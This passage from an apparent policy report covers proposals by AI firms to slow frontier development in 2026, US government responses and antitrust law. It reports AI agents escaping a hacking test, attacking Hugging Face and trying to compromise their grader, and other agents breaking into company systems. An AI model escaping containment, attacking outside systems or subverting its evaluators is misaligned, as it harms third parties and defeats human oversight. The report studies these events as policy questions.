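# Would the US Government Step Into an AI Slowdown Led by the Companies?

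## The companies' proposal and the ways a government could respond

The few firms that build the most capable general AI models are usually called frontier AI companies. In the United States, they are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (which some sources now call SpaceXAI). Each company decides for itself when to train and release a new model, partly based on what it expects the others to do. In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies said that the work was moving too fast to be safe, and one of them asked Washington for help in slowing it down. Whether the US government would help, refuse or act on its own depends on law, politics and what the executives were asking for, which differed among them.

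### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Under this "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to test and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. But he thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

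Two things convinced him. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which he said had begun across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their closed test environment. Nearly all of the agents were running an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to compromise the system grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

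The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same bad aims could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one person's forecast, and much of his case for acting now depends on it.

In July, about two months before Amodei's essay, more than 1,000 employees of AI firms had already signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. The figure comes from Bloomberg, as cited in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

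His plan has three steps, which a company or government need not take strictly in order.

The first step is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. The Indian Express reported that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk teams. They would examine training as well as finished models, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei took the model from banking, where supervisors work inside the banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step immediately and unilaterally. The obvious weakness is that the company hires its own evaluators. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, says Anthropic has since engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.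 The blogger thezvi likes the commitment, but judged in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight sketch how such a limit might work. If a model showed a dangerous capability, such as breaking into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before training it further or releasing it. The companies could also limit the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

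The third step is for the US and other democratic governments to try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, which in practice means China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei set out four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI help with biological weapons, through testing of powerful models before release and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, to a full pause. He doubts that a full pause is likely, because it would be hard to verify. He also wants to keep advanced chips away from China and widen the American lead first, so he is asking in the same essay for the US both to slow down and to pull further ahead.

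Only the second step needs the government's permission. Anthropic could give evaluators access without asking anyone, though Amodei would like governments to require the same of its rivals, and governments would carry out the third step themselves. But an agreement among competitors to hold back a product raises antitrust problems, so Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote, he described that support as government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. He wrote that regulating all US frontier companies would work better than a voluntary pact because it would also cover those that refuse to cooperate, but he proposed the voluntary route for the meantime because laws take time.

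### Who agreed, and to what

Within two days the heads of three rival developers had backed him, and headlines reported a consensus. It was thinner than it looked.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closest to Amodei's position. He agreed on 12 September that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators with employee-like access. The next day he disagreed with Amodei on the point that matters most to Washington. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but could start this work without waiting for Congress or an antitrust exemption. He therefore endorsed the first step and the general aim but left out the request for permission.

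Musk wrote only "Dario is right", without saying what about, which is not enough to show that xAI has committed to anything.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. He pointed to his own plan of 14 July, which gives the state a larger part than Amodei's first step does, but did not offer to let evaluators into DeepMind. Under his plan, the US would set up a standards body with federal oversight and industry money, modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would hand over their frontier models up to 30 days before launch for tests of hacking ability, biological risk, resistance to misuse and signs of deception. The scheme would start as voluntary and later become a condition of selling a model in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown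 among the companies if it judged one necessary. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), an Argentine outlet's comparison of the four men's positions, notes that all of them that weekend treated slowing down as a future possibility rather than a present commitment.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed in public on 15 September. He argued that every developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed, because users will not want agents that disobey them and companies face liability for harm. Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to make it safer and more secure, and he wrote that it had not first asked its rivals to wait. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) prints his post in English. He also favoured independent evaluators and suggested that companies spend most of their computing power on serving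 people rather than racing towards self-improvement. He had already objected to compulsory measures in August, when he warned that any policy that slowed American releases, even by a month, could seriously damage the US lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. The same article reports that early that month a Muse model had attacked a real company during a safety test, which counts against the view that incentives are enough.

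Meta's refusal matters because its models had reached the frontier by mid-October. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that this ended any hope of pacing, since a coordinated effort fails if one party does not comply. The argument is strong against a purely voluntary pact, but "any hope" goes too far because a law could bind Meta whether it agreed or not.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of the industry uses to train its models, so a slowdown would cost him directly. On 14 September he took a call from President Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and held his phone to the microphone. When Trump spoke against slowing AI, Huang told him that he was right and that "we" would not let it happen, according to *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Days later he put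 the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero and said that the companies must have "ulterior reasons" for their warnings. He treats safety as an engineering problem that existing law can police, and he suspects that the companies want relief from that law, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, thought his position had hardened, because he had earlier said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. But he said much the same at the Los Angeles conference, so he seems to hold both views, which are compatible.

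Huang and Zuckerberg, then, object to an agreement between companies and to new government rules, but not to a company slowing itself down. Much of the September dispute came from people using one word for all three.

### Three things that "slowdown" can mean

In a unilateral delay, a company decides on its own to postpone training or release. The clearest case came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the delay.

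OpenAI has taken similar steps under more pressure. It paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also held back its largest planned training run while it put new guardrails in place, The Indian Express reported.

Companies don't need permission for such delays. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, argued that companies that do not want to build superintelligence can simply not build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations first looks like blackmail. The counterargument is that a company that waits alone loses ground. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies do delay on their own, but competition probably keeps those delays short.

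A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among rivals to limit how fast they train, improve or release models. Amodei's second step would be one, and so would a slowdown arranged by Hassabis's standards body. The executives did not endorse any such agreement in September. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But companies can share what they know about a dangerous flaw and still race each other, while an agreement on speed would require a much bigger commitment from them and much more leeway under the law.

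In a limit set by law, the government fixes the pace and companies must follow it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, includes such a limit among the five principles of its legislative outline. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train future ones, and the government could halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. Anthropic is trying a voluntary waiting period of 14 days. The difference roughly suggests how much further a company might go if its rivals had to do the same. Some politicians want far more. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the September essay by calling for a full pause, a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, as The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reported.

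### What a government could do

Faced with any of this, a government has roughly seven options:

1. Leave it alone. Companies delay when they see fit, and evaluators work under private contracts. Trump's first answer in September, that existing criminal and civil law can deal with AI, was close to this.
2. Block it. Antitrust enforcers could sue over an agreement to slow down, or the fear of a suit could stop the companies from signing one.
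3. Permit it. Officials could issue guidance, review a particular plan in advance or supervise an industry agreement themselves, and Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that shields specified cooperation between competitors.
4. Compel a company to continue. A president who thought that a delay helped China might order a developer to keep supplying the government, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950 that lets the president put defence contracts first.
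5. Halt a developer, or take it over.
6. Legislate the pace, for every developer at once.
7. Negotiate it abroad, so that a slower America does not simply mean a faster China.

A government can combine these responses. It could block a private pact because it distrusts the companies, then write much the same limits into law. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, leaned toward this approach when he wrote that the speed of frontier research is "too important to be left to the labs".

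Parts of the US government can also contradict each other, because they have separate powers. The president sets policy for the federal executive, but agencies apply the law, and two of them share antitrust enforcement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that requests for regulation together with an exemption set off all his alarm bells, though he called this a personal opinion and said that Trump would set AI policy. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Both officials doubted that the companies need a special exemption.

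Congress can overrule the agencies by statute. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers were skeptical of a waiver, but large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections have made a safety law more likely, even with a president who says he will not stifle AI. Courts can also intervene if a competitor or customer brings a private suit. An agency's promise not to sue does not prevent such suits, so it is weaker than an exemption in statute.

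States have done most of the AI regulation so far, and Washington is still debating whether a federal law should preempt, or override, their rules. Amodei wants any federal bill to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. Under that arrangement, the White House could urge a company to speed up while a state legislature required it to wait.

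## What the White House did, September to December 2026

President Trump refused the companies' September appeal. But his administration had delayed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI three months earlier, so he cannot have objected to every kind of delay.

### Vetting models before release

Through 2025 and into early 2026, Trump mostly kept the federal government out of AI. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office and tried to stop the states from writing their own rules. The administration changed its mind because of how powerful Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models were, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

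Under the resulting voluntary plan, developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to the public. The White House arranged a signing ceremony for 21 May but abruptly cancelled it. A blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), attributes the cancellation to David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who reportedly warned the president against even a voluntary review. This is thin sourcing for an important claim, which would mean that one adviser nearly stopped the policy.

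If so, he only delayed it, and Trump signed an order in early June. According to the same post, the order required the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime. It addressed cybersecurity and national security but not the broader safety and transparency concerns that had shaped Biden's approach. Demis Hassabis chose the same 30-day window when he proposed his standards body in July, so his plan was perhaps closer to existing policy than it looked.

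The White House went much further before anyone had put the order into practice. It imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, and this stopped the company from releasing its new product. In late June it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the administration had approved. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that the government would decide who got its most powerful model first. At about the same time, the administration lifted part of the ban on Anthropic's most advanced model but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why.

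Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the result was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". He called the system behind it "opaque, almost vibes-based". "Moratorium" is a critic's word, and Khan worked for a Democratic administration, but people close to the industry had much the same complaints. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wanted a formal process in place of one-off licences. An adviser who works with several of the labs said that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Industry representatives feared that pressing the White House for answers would lead to more export controls on them.

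So the US government had already imposed a slowdown of a sort, without asking the companies to agree. But from Amodei's point of view it slowed the wrong thing, because the June measures covered only the release of models. A company could still train stronger models in private and use them to build the next ones. The government also improvised the measures for one company at a time, and they did not last in that form. When OpenAI held back its latest model on 28 September, it acted on its own researchers' safety concerns.

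### What Trump and Sacks said in September

Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction on 10 September, before Amodei's essay appeared. Reporters raised the subject again on the 13th, at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told them that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that the call he rejected came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Together, these companies build most of the models with which he hopes to beat China.

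The next day, he spoke against slowing AI in the phone call that Jensen Huang held up to a microphone in Los Angeles, and he claimed in a post that the government already had criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He repeated the claim in person to reporters on 29 September, saying that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

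This has some merit, since AI companies have no immunity from criminal law, but it is a poor answer to Amodei. American hacking law mostly punishes people who knowingly break into computers, and it isn't clear that a developer whose agents escape from a test has done that. Prosecutors also usually act after the harm is done, and an indictment would do little after the kind of attack Amodei fears.

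Sacks made a more careful argument. He replied to Amodei that companies can simply not build superintelligence, which implies that they may slow down but that the government doesn't owe them official cover. This fits his reported role in the May cancellation, when he opposed even voluntary government review.

The position slightly favors going fast, although it sounds neutral. A company that slows down alone needs no protection, but rivals that agree to slow down together probably do. If the government allows slowdowns but refuses to protect joint ones, companies can only slow down unilaterally, and competition keeps those slowdowns short.

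It is uncertain how far Sacks spoke for the president. In late September, Basu (2026) still described him as a Trump adviser on AI in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but Sacks was no longer czar. His influence depended on whether Trump listened to him, and in June Trump had signed the vetting order anyway.

Trump's language had not softened by the end of September. On the morning of 29 September he unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find government services, and promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. He said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". The two countries had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he made clear that he had been reluctant. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, as The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle'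 AI as leading executives urge caution* reported. He signed a document on AI safety within hours of making these remarks.

### What the six companies signed

The signing followed a nearly two-hour White House lunch with almost two dozen technology executives. Six of them signed alongside Trump: Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several guests who did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

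The document is one page long. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text that The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes. Zuckerberg had argued almost exactly this two weeks earlier, when he refused to join the call for pacing. The signatories then commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

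1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are working as intended.
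4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The hacking clause in the first layer came after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. After the list, the companies agree to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They promise to carry out the controls whether or not a law requires it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also prints most of the text.

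Only the third layer involves an outside auditor, and the signatories left most of its terms open. They did not provide for a government-appointed auditor or agree on a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They also did not name the auditors. Amodei had promised his embedded evaluators employee-like access and the freedom to publish, but the accord gives auditors no right to either.

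Under the accord, the auditor also checks only whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the company sets up a monitor to catch only crude hacking attempts, and the monitor catches them, an auditor could honestly report that the control works even if subtler attacks go unnoticed. A demanding auditor would object to such a weak control, but the company decides whether to hire one.

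*Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal analysis in National Law Review, is more favorable to this part. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies all use independent audits, on the sound principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Detailed technical rules might also be obsolete soon after a regulator wrote them, which is a fair reason not to fix the method in advance. But the comparison with banking is limited, because banks also answer to government supervisors who can punish them. Amodei had taken these supervisors as his model, but the accord includes only the auditors.

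The accord contains no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as the same analysis points out. If a company skipped the outside assessment and its next model broke into someone else's network, nothing in the four layers would oblige the company to tell the government about the break-in or to stop work on the model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that a violator risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

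There may be one legal route, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. The FTC would have to show that the promise was specific enough to break, which words like "robust" would make hard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes much of the framework but thinks it leaves important questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

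None of the commitments directly limits the pace of development. They do not cap the size or speed of a training run or require a waiting period before a release. Unlike the agreement that Holland & Knight sketched, they also do not name a level of capability at which a developer must stop for further checks. A company that took the first layer seriously would probably lose some time to monitoring and repairs, and a cautious board committee might postpone a launch, but a careless company could sign the same commitments and continue as before.

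Trump came closest to endorsing cooperation between rivals when he signed a document in which competitors agree to meet regularly and write standards together. But the meetings are about safety practices rather than the speed of AI development, and the document has no legal force, so it cannot protect anyone from an antitrust suit.

People with very different views found something to like in the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as finished. The accord suited Zuckerberg and Sacks better than Amodei, since it gave them self-regulation and gave him none of the limits on speed he had asked for. After the export controls in June, the companies also had good reason to avoid angering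 the president, so their signatures are weak evidence that they thought the accord was enough.

Observers disagreed about which way the White House had moved. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, saw more openness to safety, because Trump had earlier dismissed doomsday fears as "a hoax" and his officials had distrusted outside evaluators. Many of those evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), compared the accord with the June vetting order instead and concluded that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". The two readings are compatible, because Trump had come to accept outside checks but now let the companies choose who would do them, whereas in June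 he had wanted the government to examine the models itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it as the start of an era. The change is mostly branding, but the order also gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of the new term, and Trump wants Congress to put the term into law. If Congress ever uses the term to regulate AI, the definition will determine which models the law covers.

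Around the same time, Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it or how it would work. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

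In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump told the Force to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. He did not mention safety or the pace of development. The Force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and religious organisations.

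The Force's more concrete task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play. That deadline, counted from the announcement, falls at the beginning of February 2027, so early December was only the halfway point. The Force must also review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It will then recommend how the government could respond better, including by using powers it already has, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

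This second task could matter more than it sounds, because the accord does not require companies to report incidents to Washington and the review could lead to a system that does. The review could also give some substance to Trump's claim that existing law is enough, since someone would have to write down which laws he means and what they allow an agency to do before a model causes harm.

As announced, the Force coordinates other parts of government. Trump did not give it power to license a model, inspect a company or fine one, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. But its leaders have considerable powers in their own jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Ferguson can bring antitrust and consumer protection cases, and he has said he is suspicious of companies that ask for an exemption. If the group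 concluded that a slowdown or a particular model was dangerous, its members could act without waiting for a new law.

Clayton is a corporate lawyer rather than a technologist. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. The SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It also oversees FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator on which Hassabis based his plan for AI. Trump therefore chose someone who has run the kind of arrangement that Hassabis wants, but that is not enough to infer that Clayton wants the same for AI.

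Clayton's statements suggest that he favors speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, and he argued that being first would leave the country better able to deal with the risks, especially those from its adversaries. Amodei also wants an American lead but would use some of it for safety work, whereas Clayton sees keeping the lead as a safety measure. Trump's boast that the US is "leading by a lot" is in tension with Clayton's argument, since a country with a large lead could delay briefly and stay ahead.

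### Delays by a single company

A president who objected to one company's delay could criticise the company by name, threaten its government contracts or order it to carry on. Trump had several chances to do so, including when Meta delayed Muse and when OpenAI paused training Astra.

OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back a model is the best test, because it came the day before the lunch, when the White House was paying the closest attention. Altman spoke openly about it, telling CNBC on the day of the lunch, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." "Pacing" was also Amodei's word for what his own company was doing. In the Associated Press reports carried by The Korea Times and Business Standard, Trump spoke that day against government limits on AI but did not attack OpenAI for its decision. He signed the accord alongside the company's president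 and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", a term that covers a developer's decision to keep an unsafe model off the market.

In June the administration restricted releases that the companies wanted to make. In September Trump signed an accord that leaves each developer free to wait as long as it likes, and in October he set up a group to study what the government should do. None of these steps pushed a company to train or release anything sooner. Trump's speeches were much more hostile to slowing down than his policy was. When he was specific, he opposed limits set by the government, and Sacks opposed giving the companies official backing.

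Still, the distinction between a company's own choice and national policy came from Sacks, and Trump often spoke as if slowing AI were wrong whoever did it. The "negative forces" he complained about in Ireland appeared to include executives who at that point had promised little more than to let evaluators in. His tolerance of company delays may therefore depend on circumstances. Each delay so far has been fairly short, and while one company waited its rivals kept going, so the country as a whole hardly slowed. A president who believes there is no second place can accept that. He might react differently if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided, separately and legally, to stop for six months.

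On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its own pretraining, which by Sacks's reasoning is the company's own business. But Amodei also asked that day for a compulsory waiting period for every developer, the kind of national limit that Trump had repeatedly rejected in September.

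## How antitrust law could block an agreement to slow down

Anthropic didn't need anyone's consent to postpone its own training run in November. If it had agreed with OpenAI that both would wait, the two companies could have faced lawsuits and, in theory, criminal charges. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, has banned any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" since 1890. The Supreme Court has long read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints, because a contract restrains whoever signs it and a literal reading would outlaw most business contracts. A court therefore asks whether rivals made an agreement, and then whether it was unreasonable.

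### What counts as an agreement

Rivals can make an agreement without writing it down or even saying it aloud. They only need to commit to a common plan, and a judge or jury can infer that commitment from what they did. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors and named all eight as addressees, so each knew that the others had the same letter. Among other things, he asked them to insist on a minimum ticket price for later showings of their films. The distributors largely did what he asked. Nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court still found an agreement, because each had known that the plan called for joint action and had gone along with it.

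Companies may still watch each other and react in the same way. If Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI has less to lose by waiting and may decide to wait too. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs who can point only to parallel behaviour usually lose before they see any of the companies' internal documents.

On 18 September, four AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the executives' statements that month amounted to an agreement to slow down. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and argue that a slower pace makes those subscriptions worth less, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más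 despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' public messages that day as the acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

*Interstate Circuit* is probably the best precedent for a claim that the companies agreed to slow down. Amodei's essay, like the letter in that case, proposed a plan to competing companies all at once, and much of his plan makes little sense unless they join. But the film distributors received specific terms and then carried them out. The claim looks weak on the public record because Amodei's essay did not set a date, a cap or a length of delay, and the executives who replied endorsed different things.

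The private record might be worse for the companies. OpenAI's chief lobbyist has said that his company spent weeks working on safety with Anthropic and Google. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they will search the records of those talks for any mention of timing. So far the reported disputes have been over procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and have its dispute arbitrated outside court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the others. That ruling does not settle whether there was an agreement.

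The FTC treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even if nobody accepts it, and it has applied this rule to public statements. In 2006 the coupon publisher Valassis settled FTC charges that it had invited its main rival to stop competing on price during a conference call with investors. Amodei's essay falls far short of such an invitation. But a company that published exact terms, such as a promise to cap its training runs if three named rivals did the same, would be taking a legal risk before any of them replied.

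### Why a slowdown resembles a cut in output

Under the per se rule, agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to keep it from pushing prices down. The Supreme Court held that it did not matter whether the resulting prices were reasonable or whether competition had been ruinous.

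Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which has three steps, as set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example through higher prices or worse products. If it does, the companies must show that the agreement also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. According to a count the Supreme Court cited in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), courts had disposed of about 90% of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 because the plaintiff failed at the first step.

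Holland & Knight think that which test applies would determine whether a pacing agreement is legal. They describe an output restriction broadly, as a limit on the "quantity, quality or pace of production".

Frontier developers release too few models for a count of them to be a useful measure of output. They compete mainly on how capable their models are and how soon the next one arrives. If the leading companies agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers pay the same monthly fee for a worse product than competition would have provided. The measures Amodei suggested look even more like ordinary output limits because several of them restrict what goes into a model, such as the computing power used in training, much as bakers might agree to buy less flour.

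The government has challenged an agreement to slow a technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court decided whether such an agreement is illegal per se. The alleged delay also harmed public health by keeping cleaner cars off the road, whereas an AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public. But the case shows that the department can treat an agreement about when to introduce a technology as a restraint of trade, even if the companies haven't agreed on prices or output.

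Companies could reasonably reply that slowing their training need not reduce output, because they could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. They might even sell more, since chips that aren't training a new model can serve users of the old one. But the slowdown would reduce output as measured by next year's models, so a court would have to decide whether those or today's sales matter.

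### Why safety is a poor defence

The companies' obvious defense is that they are slowing down to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar defense from engineers in 1978.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from competitive bidding. An engineer could not discuss fees until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would push its members to cut corners and endanger public safety. The argument had some merit, since a client who picks the cheapest design for a bridge may well get a worse bridge.

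In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to weigh the engineers' safety argument. Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable." Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and engineers who wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one. He added that exempting dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

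This is a serious problem for a pacing pact even if the companies escape the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, a court counts benefits to competition rather than good consequences in general, and a lower risk of disaster is not automatically a benefit to competition. The companies' lawyers would most need to avoid arguing that competition makes every developer move faster than is safe, which is close to what the engineers said. But the companies and their staff have been publishing that argument. It is Amodei's case for coordination, and the July statement about competitive pressure is an even plainer version of it.

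The ruling leaves a little room for a profession's rules, because the Court accepted that they might sometimes promote competition. The engineers had banned bidding on every project, simple or complicated. A narrow rule that helps customers judge what they are buying is easier to defend than a general limit on competing.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) rules out another defence, that the people involved were sincere and their cause was good. About 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, regularly represented poor defendants for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases to demand higher pay, and the city gave in within about two weeks.

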